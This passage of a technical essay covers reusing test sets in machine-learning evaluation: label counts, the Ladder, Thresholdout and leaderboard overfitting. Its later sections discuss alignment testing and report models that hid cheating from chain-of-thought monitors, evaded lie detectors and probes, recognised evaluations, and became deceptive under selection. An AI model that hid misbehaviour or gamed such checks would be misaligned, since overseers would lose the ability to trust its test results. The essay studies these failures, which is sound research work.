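With 32 steps, retirement at the second pass means covering 528 models, which takes 3,096 labels. Retirement at the third pass means 5,488 models and 3,565 labels. So 560 labels, or 22% more, are enough to let a test set survive its first pass. At a 7% pass rate, this extends its average life from 12.9 commits to 22.4. The numbers of labels per commit are:

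| Share of commits that pass | Retire at first pass | Retire at second pass | Retire at third pass | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 98 | 112 | 196 |
| 7% | 197 | 138 | 127 | 196 |
| 20% | 508 | 311 | 241 | 196 |
| 50% | 1,268 | 774 | 594 | 196 |

Retiring a test set at the first pass requires the fewest labels only when passes are very rare. At a pass rate of 7%, it requires as many labels as full release, and waiting for the third pass would require about a third fewer. The break-even pass rate with full release rises to about 12% for retirement at the second pass and 16% for retirement at the third. These figures are calculated from the bounds and an assumed pass rate, and no team has tested them in ease.ml/ci as published.

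This way of counting has a published precedent. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called SparseValidate, which answers an analyst's yes-or-no questions about a holdout set with a 1 or a 0. It stops after m questions or B answers of 1, whichever comes first. If any question fixed in advance would get a 1 with probability at most β, the theorem limits the probability for a question chosen based on earlier answers to β times the number of answer strings the analyst could have seen. That number is at most m^B, but without the limit on 1s it could reach 2^(m−1). According to the paper, a union bound over the strings would also prove the result.

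The two counts match if B is k − 1. The theorem allows for one more 1 than first-change release does because it also covers a question that the analyst writes after the last permitted 1.

In SparseValidate, a 1 normally means that a finding from the training data failed to hold up on the holdout set. The rare answer that counts against the budget is a failed check, whereas in first-change release it is a pass. The counting is the same either way, because a test set can judge many models if the developer nearly always gets the same answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* leaves it to the analyst to use the budget sparingly. A developer under first-change release has a similar responsibility, and might combine several small changes into one commit rather than use up a test set on each.

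### Rare, large improvements

Renggli and colleagues recommend first-change release for tests that are hard to pass or hard to fail. The test in their use case F3 is hard to pass because the team puts a new model into production only after a significant improvement. Its condition, *n* − *o* > c, has the same form as in F2, where each version has to beat the last, but with a larger threshold c.

A large threshold makes passes rare and also allows a wide tolerance. For the condition *n* − *o* > 0.10 +/− 0.05, with a reliability of 0.9999 and 32 steps, a test set needs 10,696 labels under first-change release and 25,668 under full release. If one commit in 32 passes, a first-change set lasts about 20 commits on average, so it uses about 520 labels per commit, compared with 800 under full release. For F2 at one-point tolerance, the basic method would require 267,385 labels per set, and the owner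 would have to supply that many again after every pass.

F3 is used with the *fp-free* mode, and this combination saves test sets and keeps weak models out of production. A model passes only if its measured gain is above 15 points. In *fn-free* mode, any model with a measured gain above 5 points would pass, and the owner would use up test sets on models that fall well short of the threshold.

The team also has to decide which model counts as the "old model". If it is the last model released to production, a team that improves by one point per commit will eventually pass because its gains add up. If it is the previous commit, the same team will almost never pass, however good its model becomes.

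The developer gets results from this test quickly, but they offer less guidance than one might expect. Most results are fails, and a developer who has made a one-point improvement can usually tell without a test that it falls short of ten points. The development set remains the main guide for day-to-day choices, much as it does under hidden release.

Hidden release would need even fewer labels per commit, but in F3 the developer can see when a commit is released, which reveals that it passed. First-change release avoids this problem because the test set is retired as soon as the result becomes visible.

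### Having the next test set ready

Under first-change release, nobody can predict when a new test set will be needed. At a 7% pass rate, 30% of test sets go out of use within five commits, while 10% go through all 32 commits without a pass. Under full release, the owner knows from the start how many commits the set will serve.

The system's alarm does not shorten the labelling. At ten seconds per label, one person needs about seven hours for 2,536 labels and nearly four working days for the 10,696 in the F3 example. Until the labels are ready, either the team stops testing or the developer works without results.

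An owner can label spare sets in advance, but this uses up much of the saving in labels. In the accuracy-floor example, one set in use and one spare require 5,072 labels before the first commit, while a single set for full release requires 6,279 and is certain to last for all 32 commits. With two spares the total rises to 7,608, and at a 7% pass rate there is still a 37% chance that all three sets will run out before the 32nd commit. Unused spares can serve the following month, so over a long project the drawback is mostly that the labelling has to be done earlier. For a project that lasts only a month or two, full release may be the safer choice even when first-change release needs fewer labels on average.

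Retiring the test set at the second pass is a cheaper way to keep a reserve. An owner who supplies 3,096 labels at the start can keep using the set after the first pass until a replacement arrives or a second model passes. At a 7% pass rate and one commit a day, there is a 60% chance that no model passes in the week after the first pass, provided the step budget lasts that long.

Spare sets would last longer if the owner replaced a set only when it had begun to give misleading results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes such a scheme for estimating averages. It keeps several estimation samples in reserve and takes its answers from one at a time. It checks each answer against a separate sample, using an algorithm that reveals very little about that sample. As long as the two samples agree within a set margin, the estimation sample stays in use. When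 they disagree, the scheme discards the estimation sample and moves on to the next. First-change release uses up a test set after every success, even when the improvement is real, so a team making steady, real progress would keep its samples longer under the 2014 scheme. But it would also need a checking sample large enough to stay reliable while the team adapts to the results of the checks.

The replacement also has to be comparable with the old set. A somewhat harder set matters less for a condition on *n* − *o*, because the system can run both models on the new examples and both scores will usually fall. A floor such as *n* > 0.8 depends on only one score, so a model that would have passed on the old set can fail on a harder one. Even if two sets of 2,536 examples come from the same source, the same model's scores on them will differ somewhat by chance, though rarely by more than three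 points. The guarantee allows for ten.

If the owner gathers the new examples months later, the inputs may have changed, so a pass may not mean quite what it did before. A set collected in advance matches the old set but may not match the inputs the model now receives. Where inputs change slowly, the owner can collect enough of them for several sets at once, divide them at random and have each batch labelled only shortly before it is needed. This keeps the sets comparable and avoids paying for labels that the team may never need. The labellers have to stay one batch ahead of the developer to avoid a wait after each pass.

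## Releasing scores instead of a pass or fail

Under all three of ease.ml/ci's release policies, a developer learns at most whether a model passed. Competition hosts such as Kaggle release the score itself. If a model misses an 80% floor, the developer would like to know whether it scored 79.8% or 62%, because a near miss may need only a small adjustment. Scores also let developers compare two failed versions and see how much of a gain on the development set carried over to the test set.

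A score also reveals much more about the test set than a pass or fail. A test of 100 examples has 101 possible scores, so the developer can react in 101 ways at each step instead of two. In the accuracy-floor example (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0001, 32 steps), a union bound over every possible history of exact scores requires about 71,000 labels, compared with 6,279 for passes and fails. Fresh test sets for all 32 models would take about 81,000 labels, so under this bound, reusing one set saves only about 10,000.

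The extra detail in a score may not always help the developer much. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), AI agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far ended up doing about as well on all eight datasets as agents that saw scores.

### How random submissions climb a leaderboard

Blum and Hardt demonstrated the leak by simulating a participant who knows nothing about the answers. They generated 12,000 random yes-or-no answers and used 4,000 of them to score a public leaderboard. Nobody can predict random answers, so every submission has a true accuracy of 50%. The participant submitted random lists of answers, kept those that scored above 50% and combined them by majority vote. Each list it kept matched the 4,000 hidden answers slightly more often than chance, usually by less than a percentage point, and the vote added up these small advantages.

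The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the combined list, which did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. These results were averages over five repetitions. Zheng (2015) ran a similar test in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* with 1,000 hidden answers, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

A small step budget limits how much a developer can inflate its score. With 32 random submissions and 2,536 labels, Zheng's procedure would gain about three and a half points, which is within the five-point tolerance of the accuracy-floor example. But the gain is proportional to √(k/n), for k submissions and n labels, so four times as many submissions would double it.

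Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt proved that the error keeps growing in this way as long as the released scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places and relied mainly on limiting how often participants could submit.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, releases a new score only for a clear record. The test owner chooses a step size η, and each submission then goes through the same procedure:

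1. The system measures the model's accuracy on the test set.
2. If this beats the displayed best by more than η, the system displays the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, the system displays the old best again.

Suppose η is one percentage point and the displayed best is 80. A model that scores 81.3 would move the display to 81, but a model that scores 80.7 would leave it at 80, and so would one that scores 60. The developer cannot tell a near miss from a much worse model, so most of the guidance that scores offer is lost. The developer still gets a reliable figure for the best model so far.

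The guarantee covers only that figure. With a suitable step size, the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so with 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.1, whereas the error under ordinary score release can grow tenfold. Because of the cube root, however, halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a model fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt could not show that the cube root is unavoidable, and they left the question open.

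The union bound allows a comparison with the earlier policies. For the accuracy-floor example, the test owner needs these numbers of labels to keep every measurement within five points:

| What the developer sees | 32 steps | 365 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,536 | 3,023 |
| Each pass or fail | 6,279 | 52,442 |
| Ladder with five-point steps | about 8,400 | about 17,700 |
| Each score, rounded to five points | about 20,700 | about 223,000 |
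| Each exact score | about 71,000 | about 1 million |

The Ladder needs more labels than pass-or-fail release over a month, but only a third as many over a year. After the first submission, a display with five-point steps can rise at most 20 times, however many models the developer submits, while every submission can get either a pass or a fail. The Ladder's display is also less precise than its measurements, because it can lag behind the best model by up to five points on top of the measurement error.

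A fixed step size is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. This version displays a new score if a submission improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. In the experiment with random answers, it overstated accuracy by no more than the luckiest of k random submissions would. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so the participant collected few lists of answers worth combining.

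Zheng found a way around the automatic step size. If a new version changes only two answers and corrects both, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 answers, which is less than the gain of two, so the improvement counts as a record. Participants can raise their score by changing a couple of answers at a time, like the developer in the earlier example who kept each lucky change. Blum and Hardt had called their use of the significance test "primarily heuristic", because the test assumes models that don't depend on the test set. The version with a fixed step size isn't vulnerable to Zheng's method.

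They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, with only a few neighbouring places swapped in the top ten. The competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little to distort rankings in such a contest. It doesn't show how much overfitting the Ladder would prevent in a competition with more of it.

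### From the Ladder to ease.ml/ci

Renggli and colleagues describe the argument for their full-release bound as "similar to Ladder". Both proofs apply the union bound to every model in the tree of feedback histories, but they count the models differently.

Blum and Hardt identified each history by listing only the steps at which the displayed score rose and the new score at each. The score can rise only about 1/η times, so the list is short even for thousands of submissions, and the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the step budget. Ease.ml/ci has no such limit on passes, so the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the budget. In return, its guarantee covers the result of every model, including those that don't beat the record.

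First-change release is closer to the Ladder, because it also reduces the number of labels needed by limiting how often the feedback can change. It limits the changes by retiring the test set. The Ladder can keep its test set because no score can rise above 100%, which limits how many times the feedback can change.

The same ceiling applies to some ease.ml/ci conditions, although the published formula does not use it. One example is the condition *n* − *o* > 0.02 +/− 0.01 in *fp-free* mode, where the old model is the last one that passed. Each pass then raises the measured accuracy by more than three points, so at most nine models can pass if accuracy starts at 70%. Leaving out histories with more than nine passes reduces the 641,684 labels needed for 32 steps by about 12%. For 365 steps, it would cut the number by about 80%, to 1.1 million.

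### Several accounts and small test sets

The Ladder's guarantee assumes that a participant sees one display. A participant with several accounts sees several, and each can rise about 1/η times. Zheng extended the proof to M accounts and found that the number of labels needed for an error of ε grows as

M log(k) / ε³.

With eight accounts, the Ladder therefore needs eight times as many labels as with one, or its error can be twice as large. This is an upper bound, and Zheng did not prove that every extra account does this much damage. But a participant who opens a new account for each submission sees every score, and the Ladder then protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

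In a company, the accounts could belong to colleagues or automated agents who submit to the same test and share what they learn. A single display shared by the whole team avoids the problem, but a developer who improves on their own best model may then see no change if a colleague's model is still better.

Publishing only the ranking doesn't solve the problem. Zheng showed that if the ranking is exact, two accounts can reach a perfect score by taking turns overtaking each other.

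He doubted that the Ladder was worth using in most competitions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about a million labels to keep the error within one percentage point, and he asked why an organiser with a million labels would not give them to the participants for training.

Medical competitions, by contrast, often have data from only a few hundred patients. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested the Ladder on brain-scan measurements from 628 people. The data came from a competition to predict scores on a cognitive test used in Alzheimer's research. They divided the data into three roughly equal sets for training, the public leaderboard and final scoring, then shuffled the cognitive scores within each set so that any apparent success had to be luck.

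The Ladder kept the leaderboard accurate when a simulated participant tried each measurement once and combined those that seemed to predict best, but not when the participant added one useful-looking measurement to the model and then searched again. In an example with 120 simulated patients and 1,000 meaningless measurements, ten rounds of this search cut the leaderboard error to about 0.4, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. On new patients the error would have stayed near 1. The search took almost 10,000 submissions, far more than an organiser would normally allow.

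The Ladder let this happen because it released the accurate score of each record, which showed the participant which measurement had helped. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore made the score less precise. Their version, LadderBoot, draws random samples from the test results, with repetition, and displays the average score over these samples. The average over 1,000 or 100 samples was still precise enough to reveal which measurement had helped, but the average over ten usually was not, and the overfitting shrank. Under repeated searches, LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder at every setting they tried.

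A participant who submits the same model many times can average out the noise that blurs the scores, so the organiser has to reject duplicates or limit the number of submissions. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggested that an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300, but they had no theorem for their setting and recommended trial runs to find the limit.

### The reusable holdout

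Noise can also protect a test set without a Ladder. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes the Thresholdout algorithm. The same team, led by Cynthia Dwork, presented it in *Science* in 2015 as the reusable holdout. Thresholdout gives the developer a number for every model, but it is usually a number the developer already has.

The developer submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the training set and the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, and the developer learns only that it was about right. If they differ by more, the model has overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer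 cannot find its exact value by trial and error.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probability of any answer. Developers can't detect the influence of single examples, so they can't tune a model to them. The number of models tested can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit stays below roughly the square of that size.

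The main experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst checked each attribute against the holdout set, selected the 500 that seemed most closely related to the label in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63% on an ordinary holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy differed from the true accuracy by no more than about four points, the threshold in use. When the team gave 20 attributes a real but weak relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

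These settings were looser than the proof allows. With the published constants, the accuracy-floor example would need about 8.6 million labels, even with a budget for only one overfitted model. A test owner therefore cannot use the theorem to choose a sample size, though it shows how the number of labels needed grows.

A gated evaluation could apply the idea to the development set, since the theorem holds for any estimate the developer supplies. The developer would submit a model with its development score, and the test owner would either confirm or correct the score. This suits developers whose estimates are usually right, because one who tunes heavily on the development set would soon exhaust the budget.

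### What no method can guarantee

Other papers study how many questions one sample can answer accurately when the analyst may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm with n examples can guarantee accuracy for more than about n³ such questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n². Noise-based methods can efficiently answer nearly that many, so there is little room for improvement. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately can be exponential in n.

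Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not the sample. The analyst's questions work like the hidden marks that a film company puts in each customer's copy to trace pirates. To give accurate answers, the algorithm has to rely on its examples, and the answers gradually reveal which examples it holds. Once the analyst has identified nearly all of them, they can easily ask a question on which the sample misrepresents the population. The limit for efficient algorithms depends on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each example has enough attributes, on the order of n², the limit applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time.

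The result is a worst case, and few developers resemble this analyst. It also starts to matter only at numbers far beyond an ordinary step budget, since n² is about 6.4 million with 2,536 labels. An automated system that submits models around the clock could get closer to that figure, but the theorems do not give the constants a test owner would need to calculate a safe number.

The Ladder avoids the limit because it does not release a score for every submission. To keep a fixed accuracy over k submissions, releasing ordinary scores requires a number of labels proportional to k in the worst case. Adding noise reduces this to about √k. The Ladder needs only about log k, but it gives developers no score for models that fail to beat the best so far.

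### Several scores for each model

That advantage depends on a single definition of "best". Many benchmarks now report several scores per model, for example one for each task, and users weight them differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard that reports the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

Suppose three models take the same two tasks. The first scores 90% and 10%, the second 60% on both, and the third 10% and 90%. If the tasks are weighted equally, the second model sets a record of 60%, ten points above the first. If only the second task counts, the third model sets another record, at 90%. Each record releases new information, and the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of labels needed still grows only with log k.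 But once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of labels needed rises to about √k, and the Ladder no longer has an advantage over noise.

Allouah and Duchi also tested this on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their simulated participant submitted random rules for choosing between two existing models on each question, then combined the rules by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had done. For each benchmark, they took the 90th percentile over trials of the gap between scores on the reused test data and on held-out data. This averaged 4.1 points when the leaderboard released only new records on the overall score, and 8.4 points when it also released the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Releasing the task scores also raised the share of trials in which the participant undeservedly ranked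 first on the reused data from 49% to 95%. On one benchmark, HELM Lite, the share rose from under 1% to 99%.

The participant made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. A test owner can avoid it by fixing one weighting of the criteria in advance and releasing only the combined score, because the Ladder's original guarantee then applies regardless of the number of criteria.

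## What a larger test set cannot repair

The sample-size bounds all limit the same error, the gap between a model's score on the test examples and its score on unlimited examples from the same source. A developer who exploits chance features of one sample widens that gap, and more labeled examples narrow it. But feedback can also lead a developer to a model that passes for reasons unrelated to the property the test is meant to measure. Such a model would also pass on unlimited examples, so adding more labeled examples of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem.

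### Fitting the sample and fitting the test

The model with a true accuracy of 80% that got 87 of 100 examples right is a clear case of fitting the sample. On 10,000 examples, it would almost certainly score within about one percentage point of 80%.

As an example of fitting the test, suppose a hospital wants a model that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. A model that relies on the mark might score 90% on 100 of the hospital's images and also on 100,000, but it would be useless at a hospital with different machines. The developer may have kept whichever changes passed without ever noticing the mark. A fresh test set from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, but a few hundred images from another hospital probably would.

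The total error is the sum of two gaps:

test score − real performance = (test score − score on unlimited examples from the same source) + (score on unlimited examples from the same source − real performance).

The label counts for hidden, full and first-change release control only the gap in the first bracket.

Both problems appear in an experiment reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents developed training methods to correct ten faults in language models, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents saw benchmark scores but no test questions. Scores alone are enough to overfit a benchmark, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they infer that the agents could not do so. They do warn that their best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and so looks better than it is.

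When the agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had not worked on, for all ten faults. The gains did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark. Luck may explain part of that failure, but a method tuned to how one benchmark poses the problem would fail elsewhere no matter how many questions the benchmark had.

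*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty as a game. Society cares about a large set of tasks, and the evaluator knows only some of them. A developer who knows which tasks the benchmark covers will train for those, even if no question leaks. The evaluator can counter this by drawing tasks at random and revealing few of them, so the developer has to prepare for any task that might be drawn.

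Each revealed task weakens that incentive. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and F tasks matter in all, the upper limit on the loss from specialising is proportional to kt/(kt + F). When F is 400, this fraction reaches 9% after ten rounds at four tasks a round, and 44% at 32. The drawback of revealing fewer tasks is that a score based on four tasks is much noisier than one based on 32.

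In Truong and colleagues' simulation, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator looked for missing tasks and added them. Drawing new questions from the same distribution was not enough. First-change release replaces the test set with such a draw, so it corrects for models fitted to the particular questions in the old set, but not for models fitted to the kinds of tasks the test covers.

### Discarding every model that fails

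The distinction matters most when the tested property is hard to observe, as with alignment. An AI model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend, but a misaligned model may behave well in a test and differently in use. In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that developers should use a test for misalignment to reject models, not to train them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the wider question, summarises his example.

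Suppose one training idea in ten yields an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the results would on average be:

| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

A developer who discards every failed model and starts afresh with another idea ends up with one of the 180 that pass, and half of those are aligned. By Bayes' rule,

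P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs between five and six attempts on average.

A larger test would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned above 50% only to the extent that misaligned models pass by luck. Suppose that 4% of misaligned models pass because of a lucky draw, and that another 6% pass because they behave well on any question of this kind. Unlimited questions would screen out the 4% but not the 6%. If aligned models still passed 90% of the time, the chance that a passing model is aligned would rise to 62.5% at most.

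The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. Critics pointed out that they may not, since the same people invent them and whether they work depends on the same facts about AI. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it passes after one failed attempt, the chance is only 10%, and after two failed attempts it is about 1%. If a developer keeps trying until a model passes, the overall chance that the model is aligned is 10%, the same as before any testing. Real projects presumably fall between independence and this extreme, so anyone judging a passing model should know how many attempts came before it. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only where some ideas work and others don't.

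He also accepted that the numbers could be much worse. If 1% of ideas yield aligned models and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Several weak tests can substitute for a strong one if their errors are independent, but a model would have to pass seven such tests before its chance of being aligned exceeded 50%. Seven tests by the same laboratory would probably make many of the same errors.

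### Training the model to pass

The alternative in MacDermott's example is to penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. He assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same internal settings that is also misaligned but passes. Training would then tend to turn the failing model into the passing one. If all models end up passing, a pass carries no information, and the chance that a model is aligned stays at 10%.

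The 50% for discarding follows mathematically from the assumptions. The 10% for training is a judgement, as MacDermott himself said, because nobody can be sure what path training will take once the penalty is part of it. It might make some misaligned models aligned. If it did so for a share r of the 810 that would otherwise fail, and taught the rest to pass, then

P(aligned) = (100 + 810r) / 1,000.

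Training against the test matches discarding if it corrects about half of the misaligned models that fail (r = 0.49). It needs one attempt instead of five or six, which matters a lot when each attempt is an expensive training run.

A reply to MacDermott made the general point that there is no sharp line between training and validation. For any way of producing models,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

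Training on a test usually lowers the final test's likelihood ratio, but it can raise the odds that a model is aligned before it takes the test. If the ratio fell from 9 to 3, training would make up for the loss by raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 25%. Ordinary training also rewards some of the behaviour that such tests look for, so hardly any test is entirely separate from training. Timing may matter too, because a penalty might shape a model's values early on, when it is weak, but only teach a stronger model to pretend.

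The formula is correct, and it shows that training on a test is not always worse, but it doesn't give the size of either effect. A test owner can estimate the ratio for an unused test by running it on models deliberately made misaligned, but that estimate no longer holds once the developer trains against the test.

Opinions about the size of r differ widely. Clymer (2025) proposed an experiment in *Does training against misalignment remove it?* and expected that training against misbehaviour would generally remove it. The hypothesis was that "propensities flip faster than capabilities", meaning that a model would stop misbehaving before it learned to hide it.

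In experiments, training models against a monitor has sometimes reduced bad behaviour and sometimes taught models to hide it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious. The essay also reports that when the research group FAR trained models with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With better detectors, or tighter limits on how far training could change the model, they lied less than 25% of the time.

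*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reduce harmful or dishonest answers. When the probes stayed fixed, the models shifted their internal activity out of the flagged range and kept the bad behaviour. When the researchers updated the probes throughout training, harmful answers became rarer and honesty improved on separate tests. A newly trained probe could still detect the targeted property after this training, although the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had expected regular retraining to make later detection harder.

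These were fairly small models, and some of their improvements were odd. One model, asked for instructions to make a bomb, took "bomb" to mean a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it suggests that the model had learned to misread dangerous requests instead of refusing them. The results show that a fixed figure of 10% is too pessimistic as a general rule, but they also give a test owner little reason to trust a pass on the test that the developer trained against.

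### Discarding a version or discarding an idea

A developer can come close to training on the test by trial and error, even though none of ease.ml/ci's release policies puts the test directly into training. In continuous integration, most new versions are small changes to the last one, so a developer who drops a failed version usually keeps the idea behind it.

Suppose a developer picks one idea and submits up to 32 small variations of the model. If the idea is bad, every variation is misaligned and has a 10% chance of passing. For simplicity, suppose the results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is then 1 − 0.9³² = 97%. If the idea is good, a pass is practically certain. Out of 1,000 such developers, 100 would end up with an aligned model that passes and about 870 with a misaligned one. The chance that a passing model is aligned is back to about 10%, even though the developers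 learned only that each earlier version failed.

First-change release allows exactly this series of fails followed by a pass. Its statistical guarantee of accuracy holds for every measurement in the series. Replacing the test set after the pass doesn't help, because the misaligned model has already qualified.

Full release lets the developer build on each pass. If the variations differ in how well they evade the test, the developer can select for evasion over many steps.

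Under hidden release, the developer cannot aim at a pass, but one of a series of small commits can still pass by luck. A third party who accepts the first version that passes gets the same 10%. However, the third party also sees the other results and can judge the whole series instead. In this example, versions of an aligned model would pass about nine times in ten and versions of a misaligned one about once in ten, so ten related versions are usually enough to tell them apart. But a developer who sees no results may use the entire step budget on variations of a failed idea.

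Any of the policies can come close to MacDermott's 50% if a failed test ends the whole line of work and the next attempt starts from a different training idea. The test owner has to decide what counts as different, and a developer under pressure will be tempted to call a small change a new idea.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated repeated selection with inheritance. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief affects the test score and has a true value to the world. Models with high scores leave more copies in the next generation. When score and value were unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35%. The average true value stayed close to zero, so beliefs that scored well and did good must have spread in much the same way. When score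 and value matched perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappeared.

This toy model treats beliefs as separate items that an AI model either has or lacks, but it shows how selection can favour deceptive beliefs without anyone training for them. In Eicher's more complex versions, deception fell significantly only when the evaluator both became better at recognising true value and kept changing the test.

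### What the developer learns with a fail

A developer who learns only that the model failed knows to try something else but not what to change. The developer can start again or change something blindly. If the test owner also names a category, such as "deception", the developer can train specifically against deception, which may reduce deception in general or only the kind that the test detects. Transcripts of the failed test show exactly what the model did. They make it easiest to train the model on those cases, but they also give the developer the best chance of finding the cause.

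A model may have learned to cheat from coding exercises in its training that accept a program that passes the checks without doing the job. The developer can correct those exercises and train again, without using the test as a target. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites research in which closing such loopholes substantially reduced this kind of cheating, and quotes an Anthropic employee who called closing them the company's main defence.

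*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists this repair alongside several others. The developer can leave the affected examples out of training, penalise the behaviour, or work out a general principle from the failure and train the model to follow it. According to the essay, a simple penalty is the most likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect.

In the X-ray example, a developer told only a category such as "fails on portable images" might add more portable images from the same hospital, and the model could keep using the mark. A developer who saw the failed images could notice the mark and crop it out of all the training data. So a test owner who wants the developer to fix the cause of failures has reason to release more than one bit, provided another test remains to check the fix.

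Withholding all test results gives limited protection, because a model can change how it responds to a test without any feedback from that test. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, signs that OpenAI's o3 recognised evaluations, counted as cases where it put its suspicion into words, rose from 2% to over 20% during training aimed at its capabilities. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its passes are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and a thousand more questions in the same style would be just as easy to recognise.

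### Keeping one test out of training

A developer with several tests can train against some and hold back the rest, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends. MacDermott's numbers give an idea of how much this can weaken the screening. With two independent tests of the same quality, a developer that rejects every model failing either one needs about 11 attempts on average to get a model that passes both, and that model has a 90% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains against one test without raising the share of aligned models, and uses only the other to reject models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. To get back to 90%, the training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 50% and leave the held-back test as informative as before.

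That last condition is hard to check. Two tests with similar questions tend to miss the same flawed models, so training against one spoils the other as well. For example, images from a second hospital are a poor check if that hospital uses the same portable machines as the first.

The essay suggests that, with enough different tests, it might even be reasonable to train against all of them, since behaving well may be easier for a model than passing every test by deception. Commenters objected that some test must stay out of training. One added that developers should not train on anything similar to that test either, and considered the chain of thought the best candidate to hold back. The author agreed that held-back tests are useful but doubted that they are as essential here as in ordinary machine learning, and pointed out that parents rarely avoid teaching children good behaviour just to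 see whether it develops anyway.

The commenters have the better argument on this point. Training against every test may well produce more aligned models, as the essay suggests. But once every model passes every test, the developer can no longer tell from the results whether 10% or 90% of the models are aligned.

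## Experiments with simulated developers, a replayed competition and AI agents

The sample-size formulas protect a test owner against any developer, including one who tries to overfit. They don't show how much harm developers do in practice when they see test results, or how much worse their work is when they don't. Researchers have studied these questions with simulated developers, old competition entries and AI agents that design and train models on their own. No study compares all three of full, hidden and first-change release, so each helps with only part of the choice.

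### A simulated developer who tries to overfit

Medical device makers may want to update their machine-learning software after approval. Each update must be tested, but fresh patient data are hard to collect. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to reuse one test set safely. Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had become interested in allowing such updates. In the study's set-up, the developer learns only whether each new model was approved, which amounts to full release.

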